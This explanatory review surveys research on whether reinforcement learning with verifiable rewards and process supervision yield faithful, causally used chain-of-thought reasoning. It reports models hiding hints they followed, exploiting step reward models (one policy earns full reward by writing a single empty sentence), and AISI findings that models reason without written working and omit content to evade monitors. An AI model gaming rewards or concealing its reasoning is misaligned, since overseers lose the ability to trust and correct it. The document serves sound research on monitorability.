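*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces one measure of whether a model uses its reasoning and another of whether a reader could recover the answer from that reasoning.

For the first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Then

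CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the final answer and anything else, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p).

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and, with natural logarithms, never more than 0.69.

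Suppose two models are asked "What is 17 × 24 + 13?" and both answer 421. The table gives the probability of that answer at four cuts, and the CIR calculated from those four probabilities alone.

| Model | 25% of reasoning | 50% | 75% | 100% | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works the answer out in writing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Has the answer from the start | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

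The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For example, "17 × 24 is 408, and then I add 13" should score 1, but "First I multiply, then I add the remaining number" should score 0, because nobody can get 421 from it without the question.

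Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is correct. A model that wrote "17 × 24 is 398, and then I add 13" and answered 411 could score well on both, even though 17 × 24 is 408.

### Results on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. They chose tasks the model could already do some of the time. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, so neither measure fell on most tasks, but training also didn't reliably produce reasoning that the model used. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

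Low-scoring reasoning was often just a vague plan. On a small sudoku, the trained model wrote that it would find the missing numbers by checking each row, column and box, but its written reasoning included none of these checks. A Llama model trained on another number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its instructions.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. The threshold isn't exact. In a separate run on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and CIR still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

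A large gain in measured accuracy may also come from learning how to present an answer rather than from better problem solving. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained a smaller Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics. Its score rose from 11.1% to 75.4% when the scoring script required a particular marker before the answer, but by only 4.6 percentage points when the script also accepted answers without the marker. Some of the large gains on Reasoning Gym could have the same cause.

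To find out whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average 5 points less accurate than the ones that didn't. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that reasoning with low scores on both measures contributed nothing to accuracy.

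A low CIR isn't evidence that the models took shortcuts, because a sound calculation that the model didn't write down could also produce one. If a model writes a vague plan and then rotates a matrix in its internal computation, its answer still depends on the numbers in the question, so it is grounded under the definition used here. Yu and colleagues do suspect that their models learned shortcuts on some matrix tasks. The experiment itself establishes only the third failure described at the start, an explanation that did not produce the answer.

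### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the explanations, without the final answers, and then ran RLVR as before.

| Explanations imitated first | Final CIR (approximate) | Final SR (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
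| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. So reasoning could help on these tasks, but the model hadn't found a useful way to reason by itself. This fits the earlier theorem about GRPO, in which valid reasoning becomes more likely only if it passes the checker more often than the alternative. A vague plan that doesn't affect the answer won't pass more often, and training can't reinforce useful reasoning that the model almost never writes. But the explanations also taught the model how to solve the tasks, which may account for much of the gain in accuracy.

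The other remedy needs no expert. It adds the SR or CIR of each response to its reward:

reward = score for the answer + α × SR, or score for the answer + β × CIR.

With α or β set to 1, both measures rose and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also calculated a stricter version after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and that version also improved.

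These rewards encourage concrete steps, but the steps may still be false. In one response, a model trained with the CIR reward worked through a calculation in detail but treated hexadecimal 2 as decimal 8. Both remedies also use more than the final answer. The first supplies reasoning to imitate and the second scores the reasoning, though neither grades individual steps.

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The smallest model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. The largest ended with a high SR on more tasks, but its CIR was still close to zero on some. Much larger models that write much longer reasoning could behave differently.

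### Answers that settle early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two such models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its reasoning in three ways: training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations; stopping the model and making it answer; and having a different model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, that text had reached.

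On MMLU-Redux, multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods predicted the answer well from the beginning, long before it was clear from the text. The models had settled on an answer but kept writing as if they hadn't. On GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, where 0 means they improved equally fast. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

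Models can still settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning when problems are hard. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on difficult benchmarks, 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the model's answer had changed for the last time. In *Concise-9B* (2026), the figure for Qwen3.5-9B on a set of hard problems was 54%. But that model wrote about 16,000 tokens per problem and took more than 7,000 of them to settle, so the first half of its reasoning probably wasn't superfluous, though the second half may have been. The model also often settled on wrong answers well before the end.

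In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether settling on an answer early is a sign of a shortcut, using models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one setting, the prompt included the answer as a professor's opinion. In another, they ran RLVR on mathematics problems whose question numbers were secretly the answers. In a third, the checker wrongly accepted any multiple of 5. They classed a response as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the faulty checker.

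After each step of reasoning, they made the model start its answer and measured its confidence, meaning how concentrated its probabilities were on a few possible next tokens. Confidence was high almost from the start in shortcut responses and rose gradually in the others. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, early confidence identified shortcuts with an AUC (0.5 is chance) of 0.78 with the professor's hint and about 0.9 in the other two settings. On code, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.77. GPT-4o, which read only the reasoning, was the least successful detector overall.

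The method worked partly because the problems were hard. The model got them wrong without the hint, so high confidence at the start was suspicious. On an easy recall question, a model will also be confident from the start, because it has learned the fact. The researchers also planted the loopholes themselves, so the results show how to recognize shortcuts but not how often ordinary RLVR produces them.

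### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested finished reasoning models by adding a hint to a question, selecting the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentioned it. The share of these cases in which it did was often below 20%. Jia and Mu cite this result in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) as evidence that written reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

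That test doesn't show whether RLVR caused the omission. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tracked models through training. They gave a small Gemma model arithmetic problems along with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. As training went on, the model followed wrong guesses more often but seldom mentioned them. Its accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the score it would get by always copying the guess. As with the earlier model that read colours poorly, an accurate reward favoured a shortcut that usually worked, which fits the data view.

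The result of another experiment is harder to attribute to the training data. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only during testing. As training progressed, the model became less likely to mention a hint when it followed one. The training problems had rewarded neither hiding hints nor disclosing them.

They then kept the same reward but changed the training update so that only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. Training therefore can't directly strengthen a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. The model solved as many problems as before and followed wrong hints about as often, but when it followed one, the hint now appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time. The same outcome-only reward can therefore produce more or less transparent reasoning, depending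 on how the algorithm applies it.

A model may have used its written reasoning even if it never mentions a hint it was given. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful, and gives cases in which the hint seems to have changed the reasoning itself. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which led it to the suggested answer. A reader can see this bad argument for the answer, even though the reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

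### Evidence that the reasoning gets better

Wen and colleagues, who proved the theorem about GRPO, also tested whether valid reasoning becomes more common in practice. They were responding to a result that seemed to count against RLVR, which concerned Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem is correct. After RLVR, models do better with one attempt, but the original model often catches up when both are given enough attempts. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

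Wen and colleagues reply that a large number of attempts gives credit for luck. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the reasoning is valid as well. If D of G sampled responses have both a correct answer and valid reasoning, then

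CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose 4 of 10 responses are correct but only 1 of those has valid reasoning. With K = 2, ordinary Pass@K is 0.67 and CoT-Pass@K is 0.20.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the original model's training data ended, so recall can't explain the lead there. On two easier benchmarks the benefit was less clear, and on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, there was none.

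In their own training run, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose slowly from the start of training. After 180 steps the model got nearly all the easier training problems right, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. The judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from writing out reasoning steps the original model skipped.

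These findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because whether reasoning is valid is a separate question from whether the model uses it to reach its answer. Yu and colleagues give an example of the clearer reasoning that their model wrote after training on MATH. The model correctly finds that a region's area is 4.5, but it does so by describing the region as a triangle when it is a square with the same area. CoT-Pass@K would reject this solution, while CIR and SR could both be high. If a model wrote a perfect proof after it had settled on its answer, CoT-Pass@K would accept the solution, while CIR and SR could both be low.

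There is also evidence that RLVR can make reasoning more informative to a reader. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models, rewarding only accuracy and format. They mostly tested monitorability by adding a hint and asking another model to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced responses that the judge correctly identified, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced responses that it correctly identified, so 80% and 75% would give 0.60.

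Most of the gain came in the first 300 of 800 steps. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in that period and lowered it by 0.04 afterwards. Training on a mixture of subjects and instruction-following tasks raised it by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by 0.09 afterwards. The early gains are somewhat overstated because they use the best checkpoint within the 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually beat the starting score even if nothing has changed. Training on science data slightly lowered one model's score on science questions. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with higher monitorability.

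Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as responses became less varied and as the model paid more attention to the question. It tended to be lower when the model paid more attention to its reasoning while writing the answer. They don't attribute the gains to greater use of the reasoning, and they warn that a model could score well by tracking the question closely, including the hint, without basing its answer on its written reasoning.

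### When models use their reasoning

Many of these results fit together if models mostly use written reasoning on problems they can't solve without it. To test this directly, Jia and Mu took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Inserted errors that led to a wrong answer |
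|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of error explains little of this, because changing a number led to a wrong answer on about 4% of the school mathematics problems but 64.5% of the harder arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. On school mathematics the model usually continued as if the false step weren't there, so it must have had another way to get the result.

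DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern, with answers that settled early on recall questions and late on science questions. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, reasoning likewise helped only where CIR or SR was high. The proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues, which used a task too long for the model to solve in one step, gives the pattern a theoretical basis.

A model may also resist an inserted error because it reasons carefully. A version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 followed inserted errors less often than Gemma on all the benchmarks, which Jia and Mu attribute to a habit of checking its own work. A model that notices a false step and corrects it is using its reasoning, but it gets the same result on this test as a model that ignores the step.

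Difficulty alone doesn't make a model use its reasoning. On the eight tasks where imitation helped, Yu and colleagues' model needed better reasoning but didn't develop it from the reward alone. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability was lower on harder test questions, and that training on problems the model rarely solved improved monitorability less than training on easier ones. A model may need a hint to correctly answer a problem beyond its ability, and its reasoning may not show that it used one.

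## Process supervision: judging the steps

An answer checker gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same reward. The main argument for process supervision is that a rater who checks each step can penalize an unsupported step even when the answer is right. By the earlier odds formula, even a small penalty can make unsupported solutions rare.

The judge has to be accurate, though, because errors on single steps add up over a long solution. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and a solution fails if the judge rejects any step. A sound solution of 20 steps then fails 33% of the time. Another solution has only five steps, four of them sound and one a jump to a recalled answer. If the judge catches such jumps 30% of the time, this shorter solution fails 35% of the time, so the two earn almost the same reward. If the judge catches only 20% of them, the shorter solution fails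 26% of the time, and training favours the jump.

### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. For each version of the model, human raters checked whether the reasoning behind each of 200 correct answers contained at least one wrong step. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

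| Training | Solution picked by | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answer checks | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answer checks only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
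| Imitating human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained only on answer checks got almost as many answers right as models that imitated human solutions, but their correct answers more often contained a wrong step. Researchers often cite this as evidence for judging steps, but the "process-based" training in most of these comparisons was imitation, which gives the model good reasoning to copy instead of judging its own. After imitation, correct answers contained a wrong step about as often when the reward model had learned from step labels (3.5%) as when it had learned from final answers (4.4%). Adding answer checks after imitation also left the reasoning about as good as before.

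The figures for wrong steps are too rough for differences of a percentage point or so to be meaningful. The 19.8% is an average of two raters. It would be 7.9% if both had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

One result supports the data view. The outcome reward model learned only from whether final answers were correct, but its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels. When Uesato and colleagues used such a model as the reward in place of a direct answer check, the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, though neither version used step labels. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, where a wrong step probably leads to a wrong answer more often than it would on a benchmark with guessable answers.

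*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People marked each step of a model's solution as positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels, and it scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When this model chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On 234 newer examination questions, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

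The 78.2% measures how well a reward model selects solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result provides little evidence about what a policy learns from step rewards. The figure also includes any correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, so PRM800K contains relatively few examples of invalid reasoning that reaches a correct answer, which is the failure step judging is supposed to fix.

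In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues separated two possible reasons for the advantage: the judge considers the reasoning, and its labels show where the first mistake is. They labelled the same solutions in three ways. One set of labels came from checking the final answer. For the other two, the large step reward model judged the solutions, giving either a single verdict on each whole solution or the location of its first mistake. Reward models trained on single verdicts did better than those trained on answer checks, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the judge's rejecting correct answers with bad reasoning. Reward models trained on the location of the first mistake did best.

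Lightman and colleagues also needed about 2.6 times less data for the same performance when they mostly selected wrong solutions that a reward model had scored highly. These solutions resemble conflicting pairs, because they were wrong but had features that the reward model had learned to reward.

### Correct answers from invalid steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for correct answers, then collected its solutions that reached the correct answer on problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Four annotators examined the solutions with invalid reasoning and sorted the faults into six types.

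| Type of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 18 |
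| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Not all of these are shortcuts. A sign error that happens not to change the answer is just a mistake, and a student who forgets to rule out x = 0 may understand the problem well. Cancelling the sixes is closer to a shortcut, since it skips the arithmetic and would fail on almost any other fraction. A miracle step may also be a shortcut, if the model got the answer from somewhere other than the problem.

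To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other types of fault. Luck can't explain this on the AIME, where 64 random guesses would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time. The competition-level problems weren't easy for the model either, as it solved fewer than 20% of them on a single attempt with reasoning.

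Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized many of the answers, though they acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. Some of their examples suggest otherwise. For an AIME problem with the answer 540, nine of the 13 candidates they print are multiples of 60, and several are above 999, the highest answer the competition allows. That looks more like a partial calculation than a memory of the answer. If so, some miracle steps may be grounded in the problem, even though the model didn't write out the work.

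They also argue that training reinforces miracle steps because it rewards them as highly as sound derivations. By the odds formula, equal rewards make a miracle step more likely relative to a wrong answer, but not relative to a sound derivation. The counts come from a model that had already been trained, so they can't show whether training made miracle steps more common.

Larger models made the same kinds of mistake. GPT-5 and o4-mini, both leading models in 2025, were tested on 32 problems chosen because the small model's correct answers to them had all rested on unsound reasoning. Invalid reasoning appeared in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the problems were chosen this way, the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

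The proposed remedy is a rubric reward. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of criteria, such as checking the conditions for a transformation or linking each step to the one before. The criteria must allow any valid method. A small reward model then reads the problem, the criteria and the solution, writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. The score covers the whole solution but depends on its steps. The rubric model detected invalid solutions better than an existing step reward model, with an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.69 against 0.38. It was still far from reliable, since 17.6% of the solutions with a score of 10 were unsound.

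Mang and colleagues trained one copy of the small model with the rubric reward and another with the usual reward for correct answers. They then gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem in the 2024 AIME, and Gemini judged whether the solutions with correct answers were valid.

| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with at least one valid, correct solution | 26.7% | 62.6% |
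| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant errors | 67 | 118 |

The last four rows count faults found across the evaluation. Irrelevant errors became more common, probably because the second model wrote out more steps and so had more chances to make them. Of the AIME problems that each model could answer, the share with a valid solution rose from 46% to 75%.

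This is the best evidence here that rewarding the reasoning can reduce unsupported answers where rewarding the answer doesn't. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging steps. Gemini is far better at maths than the model being trained, and its rubrics describe what a solution to each problem needs. The rubric reward therefore changes both what is rewarded and the information available to the judge, as ContextRL did. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Gemini also judged the final solutions, but a comparison with human annotators found that it didn't favour the model trained on its rubrics.

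### Correcting phrases in descriptions of images

Feedback on parts of an answer can also work outside mathematics. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct a vision-language model's descriptions, replacing each phrase that didn't match the image, instead of ranking them. (This is a different group from Yu and colleagues who measured whether models use their reasoning.) Ranking long descriptions is hard because one may get a clock wrong and another the number of people. The average description had about 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections, most often to objects, positions and numbers.

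Yu and colleagues trained the model on pairs of corrected and original descriptions, and changed DPO so that the corrected words count for more. They replaced the log-probability of a description with

(1/N) × (sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens),

where each sum adds up the tokens' log-probabilities, γ is greater than 1 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If 4 of 64 tokens are corrections, they carry 6% of the weight in an ordinary average. With γ = 5 they carry 25%.

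With only 1,400 corrected examples, the share of responses in which human evaluators found a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The responses also became more informative by GPT-4's scoring, so the model wasn't just saying less. But Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on a human-labelled set of questions about images, and stopped cropping images during training, since cropping can remove an object that the text mentions. They report that both changes reduced hallucination, so the improvement wasn't due to the corrections alone.

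Later results suggest that part of the benefit comes from the choice of pairs. In the retest described earlier, plain DPO on these corrected pairs also reduced hallucination, although it gives no extra weight to the corrected words. The pairs still contain superficial clues, since reward models trained without images could usually pick out the corrected description from the wording. Yu and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that corrections exclude such clues because the two descriptions are otherwise the same.

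### What the theorem about outcomes covers

The results so far suggest that step feedback can help. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, cited earlier in support of the data view, asks whether it is necessary. Jia and colleagues consider a learner that receives only the total reward of each solution and has to estimate the reward of each step. Apart from a constant factor, the error in its estimate of a policy's average reward is at most

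H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions in the data, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as much for the same error. "Not fundamentally harder" here means that the data needed grows polynomially with the number of steps rather than exponentially.

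The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on C. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the 20 steps in a particular solution. It is then 2²⁰ times, or about a million times, as likely to produce the whole solution. The theorem requires coverage only of single steps in their situations, so C can stay small if many solutions pass through the same situations. In a language model, however, the situation normally includes all the text so far, so the last step and its situation determine the whole solution, and C is at least a million in this example too. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee becomes weak for long solutions unless different texts can count as the same situation.

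The theorem also concerns how well a learner can obtain a reward, whatever that reward measures. Jia and colleagues define the outcome as the sum of the true rewards for the steps. If those rewards measure validity, the outcome already includes a judgement of the reasoning. With an answer checker, however, the true reward can be 0 for every step except the last, which earns 1 if the answer is right. A learner that recovers these rewards perfectly will still give a miracle step full marks. The theorem therefore doesn't show that checking answers leads to sound reasoning.

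To avoid paying for step labels, developers often estimate them from outcomes. In the same paper, Jia and colleagues prove that one such estimate, the advantage, works as an optimal step reward for the original goal, but this result has a similar limit. The advantage is how much a step raises the expected final reward under some policy. Suppose a model in the middle of a confused derivation has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer, and writing down a recalled answer raises this to 95%. That miracle step has an advantage of 0.75, probably the highest in the solution. Step scores made this way show where a solution became likely to succeed, so they can reward the jump that a human step judge would reject.

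### Training against a step judge

People can't label every step that a policy writes during training, so a step reward model usually scores the steps instead. As with other reward models, the policy can learn to exploit this model's errors. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small Qwen2.5 model on AIME problems, with a step reward model's scores as the only reward. One run used a Skywork reward model and the other used a Qwen one. The paper's headline figures, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, cover two different failures.

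With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward on these problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained, but it can't have reflected much real progress, since accuracy stayed near zero.

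With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model looks for the first wrong step and scores each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step. A check of the final answer would have given this output no reward, so Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of reward.

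The experiment is a harsh test because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost no AIME problems, so it had little chance to raise its reward by reasoning better. On easier problems, valid steps might have been the quicker way to a high score. The result still shows that detailed feedback doesn't stop a model from exploiting its reward model.

Tiwari and colleagues also ran what amounts to a partial-input test, in which they removed the question and left only the solution. The larger Skywork model's score fell by an average of 0.20 and the Qwen model's by only 0.07. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, the Qwen model's score fell by an average of 0.85. Its score seems to depend on whether the steps conflict with the question, but not much on whether there is a question.

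Other stress tests change the text of a solution and measure how its score changes. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 solutions in ways that should not affect correctness and tested five step reward models on them. Inserting redundant restatements and checks raised the Qwen model's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. The Math-Shepherd model was more sensitive to the order of the steps. Reordering them, while keeping each step after those it depends on, lowered the correlation between its score and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. Adding words such as "clearly" had smaller effects. Even on the unaltered solutions, no model's score had a correlation with correctness above 0.44. The best of the three simple defences they tried detected altered solutions with an AUC of only 0.72.

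Padding works partly because of how a developer combines the step scores. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show that adding m steps with an average score of u to k steps with an average of r changes the overall average by

(m/(k + m)) × (u − r).

Suppose nine steps score 0.98 and one wrong step scores 0.10. The average is 0.89, and ten more harmless steps at 0.98 raise it to 0.94. The minimum stays at 0.10 however many of these steps the model adds. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used, falls from 0.083 to 0.068.

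Shihab and Afrin searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. Against the Qwen model, they found 44 such edits when they averaged the step scores and only one when they took the minimum. But taking the minimum is not a complete defence, because the policy in *Reward Under Attack* that wrote one empty sentence was trained against a minimum.

They then retrained the reward model on the edits they had found and searched again from scratch. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest gain in score fell from 0.33 to about 0.2. So retraining the judge on its mistakes helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the worst mistake is gone. In an artificial test where they knew the severity of every possible weakness, repairing 96% of the categories still left one that was 62% as severe as the original worst.

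### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Even a perfect step judge can assess only the steps a model writes. In the tests by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, small models often wrote a vague plan and got the answer some other way. Stronger models can now do much more without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

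According to a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best model tested before it had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this unprompted.

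Process supervision judges only the written steps, which limits it in two ways. A model that can solve a problem internally may write its steps afterwards, and rewarding good steps then trains it to write good explanations. The reward also can't penalize an unsupported jump that the model makes internally and covers with a valid derivation. These limits matter when the goal is to know what the model relied on, but not for some other purposes. For example, if every step of a written proof is valid, the theorem is true no matter how the model found the proof.

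### Judges that are harder to exploit

Step checks are most clearly trustworthy for proofs, because formal proof tools apply fixed rules of logic. A policy can't raise its score with fluent wording, though it can still prove the wrong statement if someone has mistranslated the problem into formal language. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FOVER that uses such tools, including the proof assistant Isabelle, to produce accurate step labels automatically. A reward model trained on these labels can then score reasoning in ordinary language. The labels are reliable, but the reward model only learns to imitate the checker, so a policy could exploit it like any other learned reward model.

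Another approach is to have the judge reason before it scores. Many newer step reward models first write a critique of the step, and some write and run code to check it. The score is often the probability the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no" at the end of the critique. Zheng and colleagues say this design helps the judge understand the solution better. The judge can redo a calculation instead of reacting to the step's wording, although its critique can be wrong.

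A judge can also keep learning while the policy does. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, the prover-verifier game, which Kirchner and colleagues applied to school mathematics in 2024. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that a weaker verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover earns them for wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier trains on solutions from both, so the sneaky prover gives it new examples of the errors it misses. The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check than those of a model trained only for correctness, but somewhat less accurate.

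Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a solution divides into steps and people can usually agree on whether a step is wrong. Recchia and colleagues call it an open question whether models trained on such step labels can find errors in fields such as medicine and law. A step in a diagnosis may be a judgement about probabilities, and two experts can disagree about it without either being careless. The corrections in RLHF-V worked because each phrase made a claim that an annotator could compare with the image.

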